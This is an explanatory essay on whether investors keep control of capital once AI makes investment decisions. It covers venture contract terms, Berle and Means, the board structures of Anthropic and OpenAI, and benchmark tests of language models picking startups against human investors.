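# Venture capital and capital ownership after advanced AI: do investors keep control when AI makes the decisions?

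## What is the difference between owning capital and directing it?

Venture capital is money that investors pool to buy stakes in young private companies, hoping to sell the stakes later for much more than they paid. Most of these investors leave the choice of companies to specialists, much as people with a workplace pension leave the choice of shares to a fund manager. The specialists have so far been human, but AI systems now do parts of their work and could in time choose the companies, run them and decide when to sell. Owners might then keep their right to the profits while having no real say in how those profits are made. Whether that is likely, and whether the right to profits would last without that say, depends on the difference between owning capital and directing it, which the word "ownership" tends to blur.

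### Claims on money and power over decisions

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, defines capital as everything productive besides labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. In finance the word also covers claims on such things, chiefly shares and bonds.

A share usually carries two kinds of right. *Cash-flow rights* are the legal claim to part of an asset's profits or sale price. *Control rights* are the legal power to make or block decisions about the asset, through votes, board seats or vetoes. The two are easily separated, since a non-voting share can pay the same dividend as a voting one, but people treat them as one thing because they so often come together.

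In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) illustrated the difference with a child who owns a business. The child has a large interest in how the business does but almost no power over it, while the guardian has great power and little interest. Means concluded that economists needed three concepts where they had been using two: ownership (having an interest), control (having power) and management (taking action).

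The guardian is also a simple example of what economists call an *agent*, someone who makes a decision for another person, the *principal*. An AI system can be an agent too. The usual worry is that the agent has more information than the principal and different goals.

*Full automation* is a state in which labour is no longer needed to produce the things people value. For Trammell, it requires both that machines could in principle supply every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. Some people might still work, even for high wages, but owning capital would matter far more than it does now. Capital's share of national income in rich countries has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent, and Trammell expects it to approach 100 percent once labour stops being a bottleneck.

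### From a pension saver to a startup

Suppose a nurse pays into a pension fund. The nurse has a claim to a pension but decides very little, perhaps which of a few schemes to join. The fund's trustees and staff decide where the money goes, and they put a small share into a venture fund.

That makes the pension fund a *limited partner*, an investor who supplies money to a venture fund and has little say in what it buys. Limited partners are typically pension funds and other institutions, according to *Common Features of Venture Capital and Buyout Funds*, and they commit their money for about ten years. The fund calls for the money as investments come up, and it restricts withdrawals. A partnership agreement sets the terms. It usually covers how the manager may call for capital, how the partners split profits, the manager's fees, and the limits on withdrawals, according to *What do I need to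 know before starting a private fund?*, a guide by staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator.

The manager is the *general partner*, who chooses and oversees the investments, sometimes through a separate advisory firm. The SEC's guide *How do private funds provide capital to early-stage companies?* says the adviser has broad discretion and generally makes all the investment decisions, within the fund's stated strategy. Huether, Robinson and colleagues (2017) give the manager's standard pay as an annual fee of 2 to 2.5 percent of committed capital, often lower in later years, plus 20 to 25 percent of the net return on investments the fund has sold, a share known as "carried interest". Choi, Metrick and Yasuda note that the contract fixes these terms when the fund starts. General partners also invest a little of their own money. The median venture manager commits 1.7 percent of the fund,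 according to *New data* from Carta, which sells record-keeping software to startups and funds.

In a startup, a venture fund typically takes a minority stake, gives advice and may take a seat on the board. It is entitled to its share of whatever the company eventually sells for, and its contract usually lets it block some decisions. The founders hold many of the remaining shares and decide what the company makes and whom it hires. If the company grows, they or the board bring in professional managers, who draw a salary, usually hold some stock, and take over most of the daily decisions.

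Trustees, a general partner, founders and managers all make decisions about the nurse's money before it pays an engineer, but the nurse makes none of them.

### What each party gets when the company sells

In a simplified example, limited partners supply all the money for a $100 million fund that charges 2 percent a year and 20 percent of profit. The annual fee stays at $2 million for ten years and comes out of their commitments, which uses up $20 million and leaves $80 million to invest.

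The fund buys 20 percent of a startup for $10 million. It spreads the other $70 million over companies that return exactly what they cost. The startup issues no new shares, so the fund still owns 20 percent when a buyer pays $500 million for the whole company some years later.

- The founders, employees and other shareholders own 80 percent and receive $400 million.
- The fund receives $100 million for its 20 percent. With the $70 million from its other holdings, it has $170 million to distribute.
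- The limited partners first get back the $100 million they paid in, including the part that went on fees. That leaves $70 million of profit.
- The general partner takes 20 percent of the profit, $14 million. Adding the $20 million of fees, it has earned $34 million over the fund's life.
- The limited partners keep the other $56 million of profit, so they end with $156 million.

If the nurse's pension fund supplied a tenth of the money, it gets back $15.6 million on its $10 million. Over ten years that is only about 4.5 percent a year (somewhat more in practice, since the money goes in gradually), even though the venture fund owned a company whose value rose tenfold. Returns depend heavily on choosing the right companies, which is why investors might consider handing the choice to a better chooser.

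Suppose an AI system replaces the general partner. It reads the pitches, picks the companies, votes the fund's shares and decides when to sell. If it makes the same picks, the limited partners still receive $156 million, because they are entitled to the first $100 million and 80 percent of anything above that, regardless of who picked the startup. Better or worse picks would change how much they receive without changing that entitlement. The $34 million would go to whichever firm operates the system. If several firms offered equally good systems, competition might push that fee down, and the limited partners would keep the difference.

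The limited partners still direct almost nothing. In this example, the human general partner loses the power to decide, which the limited partners had already given up when they signed the partnership agreement. But they now have a different kind of agent. They could question a human manager, understand at least some of the answers, and refuse to back the next fund.

### Berle and Means

Large companies went through a similar separation about a century ago. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that shareholders no longer ran the biggest American corporations, and that the managers who did owned hardly any of the shares. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) calls the book the first serious scientific study of the subject.

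The figures came from Means's article of the year before, in which he examined who actually had the power to choose the board of directors at the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929. He found that management had this power in 44 percent of the companies, which held 58 percent of the group's wealth. Owners with half or more of the stock controlled only 11 percent of the companies and 6 percent of the wealth. His most extreme example was the Pennsylvania Railroad, whose largest shareholder held 0.34 percent of the stock. Its twenty largest shareholders together held 2.7 percent, and no director held as much as 0.1 percent.

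Managers with so few shares could stay in charge because of how elections worked. A shareholder could ignore the annual vote, attend and cast a handful of shares among millions, or sign a proxy, a form that passed the vote to a committee chosen by the existing management. Means observed that this let managers virtually appoint their own successors.

Shareholders did sometimes revolt. John D. Rockefeller Jr. removed the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana in 1929, but he started with 14.5 percent of the votes, a famous name and enough money for a public campaign. An ordinary shareholder has much less reason to try. Someone who owns 0.34 percent of a company and spends a dollar trying to improve it breaks even only if the company's value rises by about $294. The other shareholders get the rest of the gain, so each shareholder would rather let someone else pay for the effort.

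Berle and Means overstated how far ownership had separated from control. *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation* (Cheffins, 2018) points out that they had direct evidence for only 21 of the 88 companies they classified as management-controlled, and inferred or presumed the rest. In 1940, a federal inquiry with legal power to demand shareholder records found that only 61 of the 200 largest companies lacked a controlling owner. Their description fits the decades after the Second World War better than it fits 1932.

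Institutions now hold most American shares, but Cheffins finds that they seldom act together to press chief executives hard. They have enough votes to do so. In the 20 largest US companies without a controlling shareholder, the five biggest institutional investors held an average of 21 percent in 2016. But asset managers compete on returns, and improving one company out of hundreds takes time and money while barely affecting a diversified portfolio. Activist hedge funds are the main exception. The big asset managers do vote, but by one count companies put 250,000 resolutions a year to their shareholders, so the managers buy recommendations from specialist advisory firms and don't often depart from them. Even shareholders with enough votes to matter therefore already get much of their judgement from outside.

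The picture also fits the United States better than most other countries. Ma and Shleifer report that in most other countries with stock markets, a family or another controlling shareholder runs the typical large company, and the main danger to everyone else is self-dealing, such as selling the company's assets cheaply to the controller's own firm or issuing shares on terms that favour the controller. A modest shareholding is enough to discourage a manager from wasting shareholders' money on a grand office, because he may enjoy only a few cents' worth of prestige for each dollar spent. It isn't enough to stop him from pocketing the money, because he then gains the whole dollar. Berle and Means thought only the law could stop that, and the cross-country research that Ma and Shleifer review largely supports them. Dispersed ownership does not last where courts and statutes protect small shareholders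 badly.

### The argument about AI, in premises

The case for thinking that owners will lose control to AI, while staying owners, has four premises:

1. AI systems make investment and business decisions better than people do.
2. Owners who want the best return therefore delegate those decisions to AI.
3. The owners' legal claim on the profits survives the delegation.
4. Their effective control over the decisions does not.

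If all four are true, owners will have roughly as much control as the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders had in 1929, but with AI in charge instead of management.

The evidence on whether AI makes better venture capital decisions comes mostly from tests that compare AI models with investors at picking startups. The value of this evidence depends largely on whether success in such tests carries over to a real fund. Trammell's essay argues that once AIs do the investing, individual flair will presumably stop mattering, because everyone with the same budget for advice will get equally good advice.

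We can answer part of the question about delegation by checking which decisions investment firms have already handed to software and which ones the law still requires a person to make. Even if software makes better decisions, an owner may not delegate to it, because the owner may care about something besides the return or may not trust a system whose reasons are hard to check.

An owner can delegate a decision without losing control of it, by keeping a veto or the right to dismiss the agent. Venture contracts show how much of this control investors keep today. Economists distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the outcome), and their model helps identify when the right to overrule a better-informed agent is still worth having.

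The survival of the claim on profits looks like the safest of the four premises, since the $156 million was the same whoever did the choosing. But Ma and Shleifer make a serious argument against it, drawing on work by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in the 1980s. They argue that shareholders receive dividends because they can vote to replace the managers, and creditors get their money because they can take a defaulting company to bankruptcy court. On that view, cash-flow rights come from control rights, and an owner who has really lost control should expect the money to stop at some point. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) discuss the same worry about schemes that would pay every citizen an income from automated production without giving them any control over the capital. They think the worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already make large transfers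 to people whose labour the market values little, especially the elderly. The nurse, who has no control over the startup but still receives a pension, is a similar counterexample. But the nurse relies on courts, regulators and trustees to make each agent in the chain pay, so the most important evidence on this premise is how owners have fared when such protections were weak or when new kinds of wealth outgrew the old.

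## How much control do venture investors hold today, including over AI companies?

Venture investors have far more control over a young company than the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders had over theirs, but they usually agree in advance to give up most of it if the company does well. The companies building advanced AI have limited investors' control even further. Two of Anthropic's largest investors have almost no voting rights, although each owns a stake worth more than $100 billion.

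### What venture contracts divide

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg 2003) was one of the first studies to compare real venture contracts with theory. Fourteen venture firms provided the documents behind 213 investments in 119 companies, made between December 1986 and April 1999. The contracts are now old, and they came from firms the two economists already knew, which were probably better than average. But venture firms usually invest in groups, and more than a hundred firms had invested on these terms, so the terms are unlikely to reflect the habits of only a few.

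Besides cash-flow rights, Kaplan and Stromberg measured several others separately:

- Board rights are the power to fill seats on the board, which hires and fires top managers and approves strategy.
- Voting rights cover matters that go to shareholders, such as a large acquisition or a new round of financing.
- Liquidation rights set the order of payment if the company closes or sells for little.
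- Other control rights include the right to demand, typically after five years, that the company buy back the investors' shares. About 79 percent of the rounds had a term like this.

Investors typically held about half of the cash-flow rights, founders 30 percent, and employees and others the remaining 20 percent. Control was divided differently and depended partly on how the company performed.

| | Investors have a majority | Founders have a majority | Neither does |
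|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats when the deal closes | 25% | 14% | 61% |
| Board seats if the company does badly | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| Shareholder votes if managers meet every target | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| Shareholder votes if managers miss their targets | 69% | 12% | 19% |

Investors often held most of the votes but not most of the board seats, because a separate agreement set who could name which directors. When neither investors nor founders had a board majority, the deciding votes usually belonged to outside directors whom the two sides had to choose together.

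If the company failed, investors' claims ranked ahead of the founders' ordinary shares in all but one of the 213 rounds, and in more than 98 percent of rounds they could claim at least their original investment. In 95 percent of rounds, the investors' special shares would turn into ordinary ones if the company went public at a high enough price. The median threshold was three times the price the investors had paid, or a return of about 31 percent a year over four years. After converting, investors kept their share of the profits but lost their extra seats, votes and liquidation rights.

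Voting control could change hands depending on later events in only 18 percent of rounds. One contract, for example, gave it to the investors if earnings fell below an agreed figure. About the same proportion of rounds had a clause giving investors control of the board if the company did badly. Nearly three quarters had some term that depended on later events, but the most common one only required founders to stay with the company to keep all their shares.

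### Why control should depend on performance

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton had already explained why a contract might shift control like this in their 1992 article *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*. They start from the fact that a contract can't specify the right decision for every situation a company might face, but it can specify who will decide. In their model, the investor cares only about money. The founder has no money, and values both money and private benefits such as independence, reputation and the pleasure of running the company.

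Suppose a startup needs $14 million from an investor. To keep the arithmetic simple, the investor gets all the money the company makes, and the founder gets only the satisfaction of running it, which they value at $5 million. (Real founders also own shares, so their interests conflict less with the investor's.) After a year, the company is equally likely to be in a good state or a bad one, and someone has to decide whether to keep it going or sell it to a bidder.

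| | Investor receives | Founder's private benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state, carry on | $20 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| Good state, sell | $22 million | $0 | $22 million |
| Bad state, carry on | $3 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| Bad state, sell | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

The founder and investor have the highest combined payoff if the company continues in the good state and is sold in the bad one. But the founder would want to continue in either state, and the investor would want to sell.

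If the founder always decides, the investor expects $11.5 million on average, so won't invest $14 million. The investor could offer the founder money to sell in the bad state, but the founder would want at least $5 million. That leaves the investor with at most $12.5 million on average, which is still too little.

If the investor always decides, the investor expects to receive $16 million and the startup gets funded. But the investor then sells a good company, which costs the two of them $3 million in total value. The founder would pay $2 million to prevent the sale but doesn't have the money.

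If the founder decides in the good state and the investor in the bad one, the investor expects $15 million, which is enough. The investor gives up a little money in the good state in exchange for much more protection in the bad one. The expected total is $17.5 million, up from $16 million when the investor always decides.

The arrangement needs a measure of performance that both sides, and if necessary a court, can check. "The company is in a bad state" is too vague to enforce, so a contract might use earnings instead. If earnings are misleading a fifth of the time, the investor's average falls to $14.5 million, unless the two sides renegotiate later. If the measure were unreliable enough, the investment would not happen.

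Founders can also keep control in both states if investors are keen enough to invest. If this startup needed only $11 million, the investor would fund it even with the founder in charge throughout, and the two could still negotiate a sale in the bad state. In the model, how much control investors need, if any, depends on how much money the founder has to raise compared with what the company can promise to pay back.

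Kaplan and Stromberg interpret their evidence as supporting theories of this kind, because the contracts gave investors more power when performance was poor. I think the theories fit boards less well. In the most common arrangement, neither side had a majority and an outsider could decide the outcome, a possibility that a two-party model leaves out.

### Founders who keep control after going public

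Once the investors' shares have become ordinary ones, the investors' power depends on how many votes an ordinary share carries. Many founders now take their companies public with *dual-class* stock, which lets them sell shares to the public while keeping most of the votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of American companies going public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

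Meta, the owner of Facebook, is the best-known case. Its public shares carry one vote each, but a second class, held almost entirely by its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, carries ten votes per share. That gives him about 61 percent of the votes with less than 14 percent of the shares. He could sell about a third of his holding and still outvote everyone else combined, because the ten-vote shares hold a majority of the votes as long as they make up more than one eleventh of all shares.

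Venture contracts typically leave founders in control when a company does well and shift control to investors when it does badly. Zuckerberg keeps control in both cases, because his votes don't shrink when Meta does badly. In 2022 Meta's share price fell by almost two thirds while the company spent heavily on virtual reality. That October, Altimeter, an investment firm that owned Meta shares, published an open letter asking for large staff cuts and a $5 billion annual limit on virtual-reality spending. About two weeks later Meta announced 11,000 job losses, and it cut another 10,000 the next year. Falling advertising revenue gave Zuckerberg his own reasons to cut staff, so the letter may have had little to do with it. Shareholders did not get their way on virtual reality, the project he cared about most, and that division went on losing more than $10 billion a year.

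Investors keep buying such shares partly because the returns have been good. In Ritter's data, which go back to 1980, dual-class technology companies outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after going public, while single-class ones underperformed by 2.4 points. But the founders who can insist on control tend to be the ones whose companies investors most want to own, so the data don't show that founder control raises returns.

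### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026 with a more elaborate structure than Meta's. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
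| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, reports that the trust elects four of the board's seven directors, though one of those four seats needs an additional approval. The general vote elects the other three. The founders' single Class F share has more votes than all Class A shares combined, so the founders can normally fill those three seats.

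Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic had already warned in its filing that Class A holders' votes would generally not change the result of any shareholder decision or board election. John D. Rockefeller Jr. could win a shareholder revolt at Standard Oil of Indiana by gathering enough votes, but Anthropic's Class A holders would lose by 50.1 to 49.9 percent even if they all voted together.

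If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it follows the split among Class A holders. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors, but the trust's right to elect the majority has no end date.

After Anthropic's IPO, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. At the offer price, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Both stakes were entirely Class N stock, so someone with one Class A share has more votes on ordinary business than Amazon or Google. The law gives Class N holders a vote only in narrow cases. Delaware law, for instance, generally lets a class of shareholders vote on a charter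 change that would harm that class in particular. If Amazon sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and the buyer can vote them, but only as part of the 49.9 percent.

Venture investors had a little more power before the offering. In October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, listed one director elected by holders of voting preferred stock, two elected by ordinary shareholders and four chosen by the trust. The preferred holders' seat was about 14 percent of the board, whereas investors filled an average of 41 percent of the seats in the contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg studied. After the offering, no seat is reserved for investors. Venture investors usually lose their special rights when a company goes public, but at Anthropic the ordinary shares they end up with can't win a vote either.

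The trust resembles the guardian in Means's example, because it has great power and Anthropic intends the trustees to be financially disinterested experts. According to Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted such a body because its legal form, the public benefit corporation, lets directors weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns but doesn't make them directly accountable for doing so. Existing trustees choose new ones, much as the railroad managers of 1929 in effect chose their own successors.

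It is less clear how independent the trust is from the founders. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly through the directors they pick (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that reading is right, final control rests with people who work at the company, not with outside investors.

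### Who elects OpenAI's board

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also separates its board from its investors, but through a charity. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise more money than donors would give. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent, while employees and other investors held the rest. Later sales of new shares dilute these stakes.

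The foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special governance rights rather than the size of its stake. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company at the reorganisation but could not appoint any directors. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation has a large financial interest in the company it controls, so its directors have to consider both the value of that stake and the nonprofit's mission.

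Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI extended its rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and committed OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Neither term gives Microsoft voting rights, but both affect what OpenAI can afford to do.

### Do investors need votes?

An investor without a vote can still refuse to invest again. In about 15 percent of the rounds that Kaplan and Stromberg examined, investors paid only part of the money at the start and released the rest if the company met its targets. Even without such terms, a startup that will run out of cash in a year has good reason to listen to the investors most likely to fund it. AI companies need so much money and computing power that this pressure could matter more for them than for an ordinary startup.

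Anthropic depends on its investors for computing capacity, sales and financing. Lichtenberg reports that it has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns that these companies might put their own computing needs first. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, and had paid half by the time of the public offering.

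But Amazon and Google also depend on Anthropic, and cutting it off would put a huge customer and their own shareholdings at risk. The public offering also gave Anthropic money that no single investor can withhold. Zinner puts the company's proceeds at about $117 billion, although $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Zinner adds that the existence of the suppliers' contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

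The dispute over OpenAI's board in November 2023 is a better test, because the directors and the investors openly disagreed. OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members, and investors had chosen none of them. On November 17, four members removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no board seat and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

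By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors stepped down. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors had the formal right to act as they did, but their decision lasted less than a week. Besides investing, Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, so the staff could have carried on with similar work there. Without Microsoft's offer of jobs, their threat to leave would have been less believable. Other investors mattered too. The venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the staff stood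 to lose a lot of money if the deal collapsed.

Still, Microsoft did not control OpenAI. It couldn't prevent Sam Altman's dismissal, and reversing it took a revolt by nearly the whole workforce. Afterwards Microsoft gained only a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors. Investors without votes could help reverse one extreme decision, but that is much less power than directing the company from month to month.

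The revolt worked because OpenAI couldn't function without its staff. If AI systems did most of the work, a walkout would put much less pressure on directors, and investors could no longer count on employees whose interests happened to match theirs. A company that supplies computing power could still threaten to withdraw it, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft might keep some influence even without votes. A venture fund that supplies only money would have influence only while the company needed more money.

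## Can AI choose startups better than venture investors?

A venture fund has the most power over a startup before it invests, because it can still refuse. The first premise of the argument about AI is that software will choose startups better than people do. Language models have matched or beaten people in several tests that used written information about founders or products, but none of these tests shows that a fund would have earned more by letting AI choose.

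Choosing is also only one of about five parts of an investor's job:

- Finding startups, ideally before other investors notice them.
- Selecting the ones worth funding.
- Winning access, which means persuading founders to take this investor's money when others are offering theirs.
- Negotiating the price and the contract.
- Supporting the founders afterwards, for instance by introducing customers or helping to hire a finance chief.

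Nearly all the tests are about selecting startups. A few are relevant to finding them, and none measures how well AI gets access to deals, negotiates or supports founders.

### Predicting success from a founder's career

Researchers were training statistical models to predict startup success long before chatbots existed. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that used company databases, Twitter and web data. Some of those studies reported beating human investors. But *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) points out that public datasets rarely record what a fund earned or wrote off. Language models made a different test possible, because they can assess a founder's profile without any training on past deals.

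*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, built from 9,000 anonymised founder profiles. Each profile lists the founder's degrees, the world rankings of their universities, their past jobs, any earlier companies they sold or took public, and the industry of the new startup. It contains no names or exact dates and nothing about the product. Most of the startups were American and began between 2010 and 2018. A founder counts as a success if the company sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million from investors. By this definition, 810 founders (9 percent) succeeded.

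Nine language models predicted who would succeed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked about 450 founders, and 131 of them had succeeded. Its *precision*, the share of its picks that were right, was 29.1 percent. Its *recall*, the share of all the successes that it found, was 16.2 percent. VCBench combines the two in one score:

F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall)

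GPT-4o had the highest F0.5 score of the nine models, 25.1 percent. The formula gives precision more weight because Chen and colleagues consider a bad pick worse than a missed success. For early screening, however, Bae and colleagues consider it worse to overlook a strong company than to spend time on a weak one. An investor can lose only the money it puts in, while a company it passed over might have returned fifty times that amount, so the model with the best F0.5 score may not be the one an investor would want.

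The score also depends on how readily a model picks founders. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision, 59.1 percent, but a recall of only 3 percent. It picked 42 founders and was right about 24. (The published precision is averaged over parts of the dataset, so it differs slightly from 24 out of 42.) A few different picks would have changed its precision a lot.

### What happens when success is rarer

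Far fewer than 9 percent of real startups succeed by this definition. Chen and colleagues put the figure at 1.9 percent for the whole market, 3.2 percent for companies backed by the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and 5.6 percent for those backed by top venture firms. GPT-4o's 29.1 percent isn't comparable with these numbers, because it is easier to pick a winner from a pool that contains more of them.

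We can correct for this by assuming that GPT-4o would pick the same share of successes and the same share of failures in a realistic pool as it did in the test. In the test, it picked about 3.9 percent of the founders who failed. Among 10,000 founders with a 1.9 percent success rate, 190 succeed and 9,810 fail. GPT-4o would pick about 31 of the successes and about 383 of the failures, so about 31 of its 414 picks would be right, a precision of 7.4 percent.

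| | Precision in VCBench | Recall in VCBench | Precision when 1.9% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 22% |
| Y Combinator | | | 3.2% |
| Top venture firms | | | 5.6% |

More than nine in ten of GPT-4o's picks would fail, but it would still outperform the top firms. The same correction in reverse gives success rates of about 14 percent for Y Combinator and 23 percent for the top firms in VCBench's pool, which has a higher share of successful startups. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures. The original paper instead scaled up the human figures in proportion, which put the top firms at about 26 percent and made GPT-4o's lead look smaller than it was.

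The comparison with people is weak for other reasons. The models could pick any founder in the dataset, whereas a venture firm can back only startups it hears about and that will take its money, which puts the firms at a disadvantage. But the best founders often approach famous firms first, and a famous firm's backing may help a company succeed, so 5.6 percent could overstate how well those firms choose. We also don't know the firms' recall. A firm that backed more companies would probably have lower precision, as the models did when they picked more founders.

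### Memory, hindsight and the people who built the test

A model might recognise a founder and recall what happened. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models to name 300 of the successful founders from their final profiles. A model without web access named 1.3 percent of them, and a model with web search named 15.1 percent. If the lower rate applied to all 810 successes, about ten founders would be recognisable. That could explain few of GPT-4o's 131 correct picks, but a sizeable share of DeepSeek-V3's 24. GPT-4o's precision was higher, at 45.8 percent, in an earlier format that hid little besides the founder's name, and the researchers suspect that recognition was the main reason.

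Models can still benefit from hindsight when the profiles are anonymous. Each profile gives the startup's industry, and the models' training data cover the years in which some industries produced many more large companies than others, while an investor in 2012 had to guess which industries would do well.

VCBench's builders also have a commercial interest in the result. One of them, Yigit Ihlamur, co-founded Vela Partners, a venture firm that promotes its use of AI, according to the firm's *World's First Product-Led and AI-Powered VC Firm Comes Out of Stealth*. Half of the profiles are private, which makes it harder to tune a system to the answers, but the organisers hold that half. By April 2026, the top system on the public leaderboard had an F0.5 score of 36.6 percent, and two others had 34.0 and 28.1 percent. Vela's researchers or their collaborators built all three.

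Those scores come from *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026), by Yagiz Ihlamur of Amazon, who has written papers with the Vela group. The paper tests a simple rule that predicts success for any founder who has already sold a company or taken one public. On a sample of 900 founders, the rule scored 28.9 percent, a little above GPT-4o's score on the full dataset. But 84 percent of the successful founders had no such history, and none of more than 120 experiments produced a reliable way to tell them from the founders who failed.

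*Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) reached 24.6 percent with a standard statistical method that runs on a laptop in under two minutes. GPT-4o's result is still impressive, because it did not have the thousands of labelled examples that such methods learn from. But if a one-line rule does about as well, beating the top firms on this test is not strong evidence of a general ability to choose startups. Ihlamur thinks that predictions from career data can't score much above 30 percent. The leaderboard suggests the limit is somewhat higher, but career data leaves out the product, the market and the price.

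### A forecast of live projects

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested predictions about 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for new products. Memory and hindsight couldn't help, because the outcomes hadn't happened yet. Every project had started after the models' training data ended, and the researchers collected all the predictions within 72 hours in the autumn of 2025 and posted them online before anyone knew the final totals.

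People and models read the same summaries of about 500 words, without the project's name or the amount raised so far. Each model compared every pair of projects, predicted which would raise more, and ranked the projects by their number of wins. It saw each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever project came first, for a total of 870 comparisons (30 × 29). A group of 346 managers split the same 870 comparisons, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors ranked all 30 projects from printed sheets, on camera and without any technology. They were MBA students or recent graduates who had worked in fields such as banking, consulting and venture capital, so they were probably less experienced than the partners of a top fund.

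The main measure was *rank correlation*, which is 1 if a predicted ranking matches the real one exactly and about 0 if it is no better than chance.

| | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
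| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | Less than 50% |

The last column compares what each forecaster's five favourite projects raised with what the five most successful projects raised. This measure is the closest of the three to a venture investor's problem, because a few companies usually produce most of a fund's gains. The Kickstarter totals were just as uneven, ranging from $10 to about $482,000, and the top five projects raised nearly nine tenths of all the money. The managers ranked the ordinary projects badly but were about as good as the leading models at finding the big ones. They also did much better on this measure than the best investor, whose overall ranking was far more accurate than theirs.

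The best model's lead over the best investor is also less certain than it looks in the table. Csaszar and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.063 for that gap, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the best of about 20 models, and the top scorer in a group that size has usually benefited from some luck. The evidence for its lead over the managers in the overall ranking is much stronger (p = 0.001). In a second set of 26 projects, which only the models ranked, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the best, though their correlations were somewhat lower.

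Human-AI teams did no better than the best model alone. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.74 for Gemini alone. But the "team" was only a mathematical blend of two finished rankings, so the investor couldn't question the model or add anything missing from the summary. An investor who has spoken to a startup's customers may know a lot that isn't in a summary.

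### Why picking winners isn't the same as earning returns

Kickstarter backers are customers who may receive a product but get no shares. A project can raise a lot of money and then lose money on every unit it ships, and a high total is weak evidence of what the company will be worth in eight years. A campaign's outcome is also known within weeks, whereas a venture investor may wait a decade for theirs.

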